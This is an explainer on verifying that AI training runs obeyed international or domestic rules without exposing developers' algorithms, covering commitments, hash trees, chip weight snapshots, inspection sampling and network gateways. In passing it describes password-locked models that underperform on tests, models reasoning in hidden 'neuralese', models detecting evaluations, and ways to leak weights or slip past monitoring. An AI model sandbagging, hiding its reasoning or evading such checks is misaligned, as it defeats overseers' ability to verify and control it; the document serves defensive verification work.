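# Checking that an AI training run obeyed the rules without exposing the developer's algorithm

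## The developer, the checker and the secret between them

Verifying AI training means establishing whether a developer trained a model under the rules it had agreed to follow. Those rules might cap the computation used or bar some kinds of data or designs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule, because someone has to identify which models, data and code the developer used so that they can be tested. Developers guard all of these, so a check has to give the checker real evidence without revealing the developer's methods. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies involved.

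### What a training run consists of

A current AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the program combines with an input to compute an output. Training sets these weights. The training code passes a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with the next batch. In large runs, hundreds or thousands of specialised chips do this together for weeks or months, and the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, from time to time.

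The code defines the model's architecture (how many layers of computation it has and what passes between them) and the procedure for updating the weights. The settings, or hyperparameters, include the size of each update and the seed for the random number generator. Both the content and the order of the data matter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls the full record of a run a "training transcript" and writes it as T = {M, D, W}, where M is the hyperparameters, D is the sequence of training data, and W is what the run produces along the way, such as intermediate copies of the weights. The record should also include the code, since the settings mean little without the program that reads them.

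The code, settings and data determine the weights almost exactly, with small variations caused by differences in how chips do arithmetic. This makes a transcript useful as evidence. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to construct a false transcript that led to the same weights.

Very little of this is visible from outside. Training a useful model and training a criminal's tool require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium, where the same types of centrifuge make reactor fuel and bomb material, depending on how long they run and how they are configured. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, inspectors who stand next to a machine without special tools will find out almost nothing about what it is computing. Power meters provide some information, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms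 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying a chip's work from its power consumption would be difficult against a well-resourced state. They add that it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, but that access would again risk exposing the developer's algorithm.

### The prover and the verifier

The literature uses two terms from cryptography. The prover is the party that ran the training and must show that it followed the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks.

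Shavit describes two settings for oversight. In domestic oversight, the verifier is a government and the provers are companies within its borders. The government can impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that break the rules and require companies to keep records, as it already does for financial transactions. In international oversight, the verifier is another government or an international body, and the prover may be a state acting together with its whole industry. Scher and Thiergart write mainly about the United States and China checking each other, but they note that many of the same mechanisms would work for a domestic regulator, which usually faces a weaker opponent.

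Rival states often act as both developer and checker. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements require each state to demonstrate its own compliance while checking everyone else's. Nuclear arms control worked this way. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors stationed outside a Russian missile factory spent two decades x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. A state in this position has reason to hesitate before demanding deep access to its rival's code, because it will have to grant the same access to its own.

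The verifier fears that it will limit its AI development while the other side secretly continues. Baker and colleagues expect that states may refuse such limits if they cannot trust others to observe them too, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

The prover risks being spied on under the pretext of inspection. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes a worst case in which the verifier is a government working with its companies to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between inspection and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff, and their historical cases show that it can badly damage a verification regime. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he worried that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers who wanted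 to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in large part because effective checks would have required inspectors to collect information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets.

How severely verification conflicts with secrecy depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond whether the developer complied, and how much the other side's spies already know. If they already know everything, an inspection gives nothing more away. Most of the technical proposals aim for a check that demonstrates compliance and discloses nothing else, which might involve no tradeoff.

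Training methods are hard to protect during an inspection. The weights of a large model take up a great deal of storage, and a thief who gets them has only one model. An algorithmic secret, meaning a method, architecture or setting that rivals lack and could copy if they saw it, may fit on a page. An inspector can memorize it, and a rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. The method may also reveal how capable the developer's models are. Harack and colleagues mention the related possibility that an inspection would expose a state that has been bluffing about its power.

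The *AI 2040 transparency plan* currently recommends what it calls total research transparency, which would give up the security of algorithmic secrets but make public discussion of whether new models are safe much better informed.

### A party that cheats only when it can hide it

Catching every violation would take enormous resources, but a concept from cryptography suggests that verifiers can often settle for less. Cryptographers had mostly designed their protocols against either a "semi-honest" opponent, which follows the rules while trying to learn more than it should, or a "malicious" one, which may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell described an opponent in between, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They believed that this was the usual case in business, finance, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment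 and a damaged reputation.

Aumann and Lindell measure protection against a covert adversary by the deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the other parties detect an attempt to cheat. This definition allows some cheating to succeed. In their protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The other party opens one at random to check it, then uses the unopened copy. If the first party tampers with one copy, the chance of detection is one half, so ε = 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

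Both Shavit and Cankaya treat the prover as a covert adversary. In Cankaya's formulation, cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If exposure would lose a developer ten times what it stood to gain, any chance of detection above one in ten would deter it.

Checking a small random sample can give the verifier a high chance of detecting fraud. If a fraction f of a record is false and the verifier checks n pieces chosen at random, the probability that all of them look clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1% and n is 300, this is about 0.05, so the verifier detects the fraud about 95% of the time. *If you can't trust then verify* gives the rule of thumb that after n checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the whole is bad. Ten thousand clean checks lower that bound to 0.03%, regardless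 of the size of the data centre.

Sampling is poor at finding rare violations, however. If one piece in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of hitting it. A few samples should reveal a forbidden architecture, since it is normally used in every step of that training, but they are likely to miss a forbidden document, which may occur only once in the data.

The covert model also depends on detection leading to blame. Cankaya points out that a mismatch in a record does not show its own cause. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have misjudged an unusual case. A prover who can pass off each anomaly as a malfunction has less to fear from random checks, but a verifier who treats every bug as a violation will soon cause the treaty to collapse. The model also does not cover a party willing to refuse inspection openly and accept the consequences.

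### Commitments

Random checks work only if the prover cannot rewrite the record after learning which piece the verifier has picked. Cryptographers solve this problem with a commitment. Brown University's course page *Application of one-way functions to commitment* explains the idea with an envelope. One person seals a written secret inside and holds the envelope in front of another. The commitment is concealing because the second person cannot read the secret, and binding because the first cannot alter it unnoticed. Later the first person hands over the envelope to reveal the secret.

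For computer files, a hash function serves as the envelope. It turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string that acts as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello", with a capital, into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

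Suppose that in March a developer gives the verifier a 64-character hash of a file of training settings, and keeps the file. When the verifier asks to check it in September, the developer presents the file under whatever confidentiality terms the two have agreed. They hash it again on a computer that both accept, and the verifier compares the result with the hash from March. If the developer has changed even one digit in the file, the two hashes will differ.

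A hash may not hide the contents of a short file. If the verifier knows that the file contains only a whole number between 1 and 1,000, it can hash all thousand candidates and see which hash matches the developer's. To prevent this, the developer usually adds a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals that string only when it reveals the file.

A developer can commit to a false record. The commitment only prevents the developer from changing the record later, so the verifier also needs independent evidence from the training run to check the record against, such as the fingerprints of weights that chips would log at random moments in Shavit's 2023 monitoring design.

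### An invented case

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Shavit puts the speed of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second at full use, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate the run takes about 1.16 million chip-days, or about 3,200 chips running for a year or 11,600 for a hundred days. Real runs need more chip-days because no developer keeps its chips fully busy.

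The developer owes part of its success to a training method that no rival has. If an equally capable model would take three times the computation without this method, a rival who copied it would save 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 2.3 million chip-days, on each model of this size.

The developer has also accepted a rule forbidding models that replace readable step-by-step reasoning with hidden internal states. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary words before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, lets a human supervisor follow the reasoning to the extent that the text reflects it faithfully. A model could instead pass long lists of numbers from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into words, an approach nicknamed "neuralese". Cankaya's sample list of rules that the United States, China and others might agree on starts with a rule of this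 kind, which requires keeping chains of thought monitorable and forbids developing frontier AI with neuralese architectures.

Outside evaluators already want to know whether AI companies' models have architectures that let them think in neuralese instead of English. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a questionnaire in which evaluators could ask companies this. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before the companies sent them back. Evaluators have only the company's word that such an answer is true.

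To do better, the verifier in the invented case must look at the architecture. The operation count doesn't help, because two runs of 10²⁶ operations can fall on opposite sides of the rule and may differ only in the few lines of code that determine what one step of reasoning passes to the next. The developer's secret method changes how information moves through the model during training, and its code is in the same file, partly in the same lines. To rule out hidden reasoning, the verifier must read the code that a rival would need to copy the method. If the developer blacked out the sensitive lines before the inspection, the verifier couldn't tell whether they contained the method or the violation.

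## What each kind of rule forces the developer to show

How much a developer must reveal depends largely on the rule negotiators choose. A verifier may need little more than a count of chips and hours to check a cap on computation, but must examine the code to check a ban on a particular design. Harack and colleagues point out that an incomplete training plan, such as one that gives the data but not the algorithm, might be enough for some rules. They think such plans deserve much more study, because states are more likely to accept an agreement that requires less sensitive information.

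Six kinds of rule differ in the evidence they call for and in what that evidence tells a verifier who sees it directly.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Does the check involve the code? | What the verifier may learn beyond compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total computation | Number of chips, their speed and hours of use; for an exact total, the model's size and the amount of data | Not for an upper bound; partly for an exact total | The scale of the run and, if the model's test scores are public, its efficiency |
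| Ban or limit on certain data | The training data, with proof that the run used it | Only to confirm which data the program reads | Sources, mixture and filtering of the data |
| Limit on a setting, such as the share of reinforcement learning | The settings and a record of each stage of training | Yes, to confirm that the settings do what their names suggest | Part of the training recipe |
| Cap on test scores | The model and a set of tests | Not for the test; possibly to rule out hidden abilities | How capable the model is, and at what |
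| Ban on an architecture or method | The code, with proof that it produced the model | Yes | The whole design, including lawful methods in the same files |
| Restriction on research | Code, experiment logs, research plans, interviews with staff | Yes, including code that never led to a finished model | Unfinished ideas and the direction of future work |

### Limits on computation, data and settings

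A verifier can put an upper bound on a run's computation without seeing any code. At the speed Shavit gives, a thousand H100 chips perform at most 8.64 × 10²² operations a day and need at least 116 days to reach 10²⁵. The true total will be lower than this bound.

A developer close to the cap will want to prove the exact total, which means disclosing more. Baker and colleagues note that training computation depends on the model's architecture and its training data. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data. If the verifier learns that a run took 10²⁵ operations and 10¹³ tokens, it can work out that the model uses about 170 billion weights.

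For rules on data, the verifier needs the data itself and evidence that the run used nothing else. Shavit's example is a rule about whether a model's training text contains code for cybersecurity exploits. The training program decides which files to read, but the verifier can confirm which files those are without understanding how the model learns from them. The risk to the developer is in revealing the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists better data, along with better algorithms, as a reason equally capable models need less computation each year. A list of sources and filters may therefore be as valuable to a rival as a training method.

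A limit on quantity may require the developer to reveal much less. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that an agreement might allow no more than 5% of a model's training data to be computer code, and also require the model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. Suppose the true share of code is 4%. A program that classifies 10,000 randomly chosen passages of equal length will usually estimate the share at 3.6% to 4.4%. The program can then report that the share is under 5% and reveal nothing else. An absolute ban is harder to check because training on a few forbidden files takes very little computation. Baker and colleagues therefore consider a rule on 90% of a frontier model's data within the scope of their methods, but not necessarily a rule on all of it.

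Data rules can also miss dangers. Harack and colleagues warn that widely known science may be enough for a model to produce insights about weapons, even if its training data contains nothing objectionable. A developer can also use distillation, in which an existing model writes the training data for a more powerful one. Harack and colleagues expect distillation to be very hard to test for, because the algorithm and the amount of computation may look ordinary.

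Checking limits on training settings exposes part of the developer's training method. For example, Shavit lists the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning as something a verifier could determine. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good results. The wording of such a rule matters because the share of steps can differ from the share of computation. If a reinforcement learning step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step, a run with 10% of its steps in reinforcement learning spends half its computation on it. The verifier also has to examine the code, since a developer could give reinforcement learning another name in the settings file.

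Some rules on settings require the developer to reveal almost nothing. A rule on starting weights is one example, because random weights contain no trade secret. Harack and colleagues propose that a developer who declares a new model should also declare a verifiable source of randomness for its starting weights. The verifier can then compare the first saved weights with that source to rule out that the developer secretly continued an earlier run.

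### Limits on scores and designs

To check a cap on test scores, the verifier needs to run the model but not to read the code. The scores directly measure the model's capability, which the developer may want to hide as much as its methods. The verifier could also run tests that the rule doesn't require. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier testing whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learning of a possible weakness in the prover's military.

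A low score proves less than a high one. Harack and colleagues treat any evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often keep discovering abilities for months after release. They also describe training code that makes a model perform badly unless the query contains a password. Inspecting the code and data might uncover the password, so checking a score cap may require the inspection of code that the cap was meant to avoid.

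Shavit also considers combined rules. For example, a model that had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code might have to score below a set level on certain tests. The developer must then give evidence of both the amount of training and the test score. The verifier can infer from the test requirement alone that the model's training passed the first threshold.

Bans on a method require the most sensitive evidence of any rule on a single run. Harack and colleagues give the example of a ban on reinforcement learning methods that can create agents able to plan over long periods. They say that algorithm code may be the most sensitive item a prover declares, because it contains many of the prover's discoveries. Automated checks only partly solve this problem. A verifier that runs a program to search the code for a certain algorithm still learns whether the developer uses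 it, and could learn much of the design from a series of such searches. The prover can refuse a search that goes too far, but the verifier may not want to show the whole search program, because the prover could then write code to evade it. Deciding whether a given piece of code fits the rule is also difficult.

Negotiators can sometimes pursue the same aim with a rule about behaviour. The developer in the invented case must show that its model doesn't reason in hidden internal states. Part of Cankaya's definition of a monitorable chain of thought is that the AI cannot perform its tasks without it. A verifier could test for this by removing or altering the written reasoning and checking whether the model still succeeds. The test would reveal the model's performance but not the secret method. It would be weaker evidence than the architecture, because a model might depend on its written reasoning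 in the test but not elsewhere.

### What results reveal without the code

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ operations and requires developers to report test scores. A developer declares a run of exactly that size, and the verifier confirms the total. The model gets a score that other developers normally need 10²⁶ operations to reach. The verifier has seen no code, but it now knows that this developer needs a tenth of the usual computation.

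A verifier can easily obtain both a model's training computation and its performance. One of the hypothetical rules in Baker and colleagues' list would have developers publish the training computation of all frontier models, their evaluation results, or both. Anyone can test a model that is on public sale, so the training computation may be the only number missing. Even a yes-or-no answer about whether training stayed under a cap can reveal a lead in training efficiency. If a public model performs like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, confirming that it stayed under a cap of 10²⁵ implies at least a tenfold lead, while confirming that it stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ reveals no lead.

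The verifier still can't tell how the developer did it, because a better algorithm, cleaner data or distillation from another model could all produce the same figures. But a rival company would learn that a large saving is possible, and a rival state that its opponent can get ten times as much from its chips as the state had assumed.

The apparent lead may also be false, since a developer that used 10²⁶ operations and hid nine tenths of them would report the same numbers. Scher suggests that evaluators look for such discrepancies by testing models for unexplained capability gains under an agreement that restrains both computation and research. Capabilities should then stop rising, so an increase would indicate progress in computation, research or both. He treats such an increase as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because researchers cannot yet predict well how training inputs affect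 a model's abilities, and because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

So an honest developer with an unusually good method gets results that look like a cheat's, and the most convincing way to clear itself may be to show the method. Harack and colleagues suggest an intermediate step, in which a sealed facility trains small models with the secret algorithm on known data and estimates how performance grows with scale. This could expose a developer whose large model does suspiciously badly in tests. But it would also directly measure the algorithm's efficiency, which may be what the developer most wanted to keep secret.

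### How much time an algorithmic secret is worth

A lead in efficiency can be expressed as the time the rest of the field would take to make the same saving. If the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, a lead of factor L equals log L / log g years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated the improvement at roughly two to six times a year. At three times a year, a tenfold lead equals about 2.1 years, and at six times a year, about 1.3.

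The invented developer's secret method, which cuts the computation for a model to a third, is worth less time but is still considerable.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Value of a tenfold lead | Value of a threefold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 6 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3 months |

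Several estimates fall near the slower end of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the reduction is about fourfold a year, and a study of openly released models estimated around threefold.

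Other methods give much faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with earlier ones they matched using less computation, and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it rests on little data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least computation any model had yet used to reach each of several capability levels. Its estimate of about 60 times a year depends on subjective weights for those levels.

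The lead itself is also uncertain, because the claim that a score "normally takes" 10²⁶ operations is based on a handful of other models, whose developers may not have published their totals. If the true figure is three times higher or lower, the lead at a threefold yearly improvement becomes 3.1 years or 1.1 years. In the worked example, the verifier can therefore be fairly sure that the developer is ahead, but not whether the lead is months or years.

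A yearly average is also a poor guide to the value of any single method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing the LSTM, an older text-processing design, with the transformer, which most current language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and amount of data. If progress is this concentrated, a few secret methods put a developer years ahead, but most give it little advantage.

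Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains depend on scale. Together, all the innovations they tested made small models only about 7.9 times more efficient, whereas an earlier estimate put the field's gain over a decade at 22,000 times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves a factor of two at 10¹⁵ operations and a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. A stolen method of this kind would be worth far more to a rival with large data centres than to one without them. The small experiments that Harack and colleagues propose could also badly underestimate the gains from a secret algorithm of this kind.

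Scher offers a rough check on these figures. He thinks groups without access to leading developers' secrets might be several months behind the frontier if they relied on openly published work. By that estimate, a two-year lead would be extraordinary, and a verifier that calculated one would have good reason to look for hidden computation first.

### Coarse rules and fine rules

Coarse rules are appealing because states can check them with information they don't mind sharing. Harack and colleagues give the example of "fixed set" hardware, in which chips stay in approved configurations that make very large models slower and more expensive to train. Inspectors would check the configuration and learn nothing about what the chips were computing. A state could also cap model size somewhat below the smallest model that seems capable of posing a serious threat. This would reduce the need to search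 the code for hidden abilities, but it would also forbid many harmless models.

Cankaya doubts that rules about a model's total training computation, or about how chips are divided between training and inference (running a finished model), would be enough to prevent covert development or deployment. A developer could report both figures truthfully and still build a model with hidden reasoning, or use an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

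Computation caps also weaken as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations must fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years to block equally capable models, or to 2.8 × 10²⁴ if efficiency rises sixfold a year. Harack and colleagues warn that some hardware configurations may be difficult to change when the cap changes.

Fine-grained rules can restrict a dangerous feature without restricting other work. Harack and colleagues think that blunt mechanisms probably cannot achieve a true ban on extremely large models, while fine-grained controls might. Those controls would require giving more information to the verifier's automated tools, and perhaps to its human agents. The extra disclosure is wasted if the rule restricts the wrong thing. Baker and colleagues note that a state may verify a technical rule perfectly and still not know whether the rule addresses the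 original concern. Shavit makes a similar point about thresholds, since nobody can yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from the scale of its training.

If the danger grows mainly with the size of the run, a cap with a wide margin is the better rule, because it protects secrets well and is relatively easy to check. Only a finer rule can address a danger that comes from the design, such as hidden reasoning.

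Cankaya tries to avoid the choice by separating the evidence a system records from the answer it discloses. His design would record enough to identify every forward pass (each time a model computes an output from an input), so the verifier could in principle check any rule. The prover would keep the records, and only an answer in an agreed form would leave the closed site. States could then adopt fine-grained rules without requiring equally fine-grained disclosure. However, the developer's secrets would depend on the security of the site, including any data link out of it. Cankaya asks readers of his draft whether he is attempting too much.

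### The privacy cost of restricting research

Limits on research force a developer to show more than any rule on a single training run does. Scher argues that a lasting halt to AI progress would require limits on research, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken a limit on computation. Much of this research uses too few chips to be detected that way. He cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a verifier would have to look at people, documents and code as well.

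Scher lists 28 mechanisms for doing this. Eight target secret projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five monitor the use of declared chips, and three are meant to prevent the development or spread of dangerous models and knowledge. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, which include loss of privacy, the research still needed and the difficulty of implementation. He does not score privacy separately.

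The least intrusive mechanisms for declared organisations tend to give weak evidence. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would cost little and reveal no methods, but it would not stop a highly competent cheat. Developers could also keep records and hand over selected ones on request. Scher expects developers to accept this more readily than full-time auditors on their premises, but the verifier would learn less. More intrusive mechanisms would have inspectors oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and might require researchers to work in secured rooms without their personal phones. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI.

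The burden would also fall on people outside the laboratories. To stop anyone from using a capable model for forbidden research, classifiers would have to examine everything that monitored chips process for users, including their prompts and the model's answers. Many AI companies already screen their own services for prohibited uses. Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list but would find it much harder to prove to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything.

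Scher's main answer to these drawbacks is automation. An AI could screen all of a developer's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and report only findings that bear on compliance. People would look further only when necessary. The inspectors would have to confirm that every required review took place and that nobody could trick or subvert the reviewing AI. Even a minimal report can reveal something about the developer's work. Scher gives the example of a finding that a piece of code "implements a novel training algorithm", from which the verifier would learn that the developer has discovered something new, though not what it is.

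Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive and unlikely to be misused. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, some of the other mechanisms could leak secrets or be used for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, and intensive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. This shift would reduce the intrusion on researchers' privacy, but the monitoring would expose the developer's algorithms just as much.

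## Fixing the record of the run before the check begins

A developer suspected of using a forbidden architecture could pass an inspection by handing over the genuine code, data and checkpoints of a smaller, lawful model it trained in the same months. The verifier therefore has to establish which run a record belongs to before anyone examines its contents. Most designs combine commitments the developer makes during training with evidence the chips or the network collect independently. The verifier then reruns parts of the training to see whether the record fits.

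### Commitments during training

The developer can commit to its code, settings and data before the first step, and to each checkpoint as the chips produce it. If it instead committed only to a single hash of the finished transcript, it would have the whole run to prepare a substitute. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes how to organise such a record.

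The scheme uses a hash tree. A program hashes every item in the record, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until a single root hash remains. The developer signs the root and gives it to the verifier. To prove later that a checkpoint was in the record, the developer presents the checkpoint and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a record with a million items, the proof needs only 20 neighbouring hashes, which reveal nothing about the other items.

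For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the tree contains the starting weights, the number of steps and a list of the data used. Berghoff calculates that if five of 2,500 stretches are false and the verifier checks 50 at random, there is a 90% chance that it will find none of the five. Those five could hide a large amount of undeclared training, because the developer could also understate how many steps each one contained. The verifier can improve its odds by favouring stretches in which the weights moved unusually far, although a careful cheat might disguise them.

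The verifier also needs to pin down how the run began. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the run's random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer chooses the number s_rand, so it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed s determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If the developer later changes one character in one document, the formula gives a different seed and an unrelated order, which will not fit the checkpoints. Finding another dataset that fits would take an impossible number of guesses. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes of the data without seeing the data.

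This works only if the developer has its data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data as it attempts tasks, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply there. That is a serious gap for enforcing any rule that limits reinforcement learning, and for checking reasoning models trained with it.

### Weight snapshots inside the chips

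Shavit proposes collecting evidence from the chips to catch a developer that commits to a false record. A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into pieces called shards and puts one on each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (built-in software that runs beneath the developer's programs) briefly halts the chip and copies its shard to storage.

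The developer keeps each snapshot of the weights. The firmware computes a hash of the snapshot and either writes the hash to memory that only the firmware can alter, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The snapshots must be taken at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could load weights that would pass the check just before each one. Shavit also proposes that the firmware log a hash of the settings and data at the start of the run, so that the developer commits to both before knowing what the snapshots will contain.

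Later, an inspector chooses a chip at random, compares its serial number with a register of chip owners, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the servers to a neutral site after removing their storage. For each hash, the developer must present the original shard and a transcript that leads to it. The shard must match the hash exactly, but a rerun of the training only has to come close to the shard, because ordinary software cannot avoid small differences in the chips' arithmetic.

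The developer must also keep transcripts of its small runs, because without a matching transcript an inspector cannot tell whether a shard came from a brief experiment or a forbidden run.

Many existing chips cannot do this. They need firmware that starts only if the chipmaker has signed it, and a lock that stops the owner from reinstalling an older version that lacks logging. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. A chip without these features could be usable if someone permanently attached it to a host processor that has them. But Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find or retrofit many of them.

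Firmware also has trouble telling AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, the verifier would have to exempt some chips and could vouch only for the rest. If the chips' owner is a state, remote reports from the chips would not be enough, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat their protections. Shavit relies on the inspection to find the damage that such tampering usually causes.

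### How many chips to inspect

One incriminating snapshot is enough, so the verifier can inspect a small sample. Shavit gives this formula for s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

| Term | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of detection that the verifier wants | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run to detect, in operations | 10²⁵ |
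| a | Operations that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips that the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of the monitoring period | 30 days |

Dividing H by a gives about 115,700 chip-days. A run spread over a year needs at least 317 chips, or 0.317% of the developer's stock. Each chip takes three snapshots in 30 days on average, so the chance that it takes none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The chance that a randomly chosen chip both belongs to the run and holds a snapshot of it is 0.317% × 95%, or about 0.3%.

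The verifier needs 763 inspections a year to reduce the chance of missing every such chip to 10%. A year contains just over twelve monitoring periods, so this is 62.7 inspections per period, or 63 in practice. Shavit's table lists 771 a year for the nearest case. That number is higher because it is for a slightly smaller run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which uses fewer chips and is a little harder to find.

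A snapshot from a run's first H operations (the threshold in the formula) doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the rules. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach at least 2H. To catch runs that total 10²⁵ operations, a verifier must set H to half that figure, which doubles the number of inspections to about 126 per period.

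Larger runs are easier to catch. With the same stock of chips, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would require only about 76 inspections a year. Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer improves a developer's odds of escape by less than 5%, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Companies that pool their chips are a greater problem, because each contributes only a small fraction of its stock. An international verifier would have to sample all of their chips as one stock.

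The chip figures are historical because Shavit based them on the H100. With a chip three times as fast, the same run would use a third as many chips and require about 188 inspections per period. Shavit also estimated that monitoring a future world stock of ten million such faster chips (more than five times the 2022 stock) for runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could handle a thousand chips, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes, had 280 in 2021. All these numbers assume that the verifier knows about every chip. Shavit would track chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable ones in 2023.

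### Taps on the network

Network taps require no changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would carry all traffic between a data centre's internal network and the outside world. The gateway would hash the content and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stored the content. Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the matching content to a closed facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such challenges would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

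Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without processing it, gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway also has to stop the developer from hiding messages in the addressing and timing of its traffic. It overwrites the adjustable fields around each message with random numbers that both sides helped generate, and sends messages on a fixed schedule.

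Cankaya and colleagues intend the gateway for existing data centres with around 100,000 chips or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, but have not yet tested a physical version.

The gateway's log is an incomplete record of training because chips exchange most of their training traffic inside the data centre, where the gateway cannot monitor it. A hidden run could therefore go unobserved. The gateway is meant to make it hard to move the resulting model out of the data centre, but a developer could hide information in the text that its models generate for customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token when the verifier's replay tolerates small numerical differences. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract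 a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Taps between servers would record data closer to the training itself. Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which such taps log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, and the verifier checks these samples against the code the developer declared. They expect that tapping the links between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would be very difficult. Encryption between chips could also make the logs unreadable.

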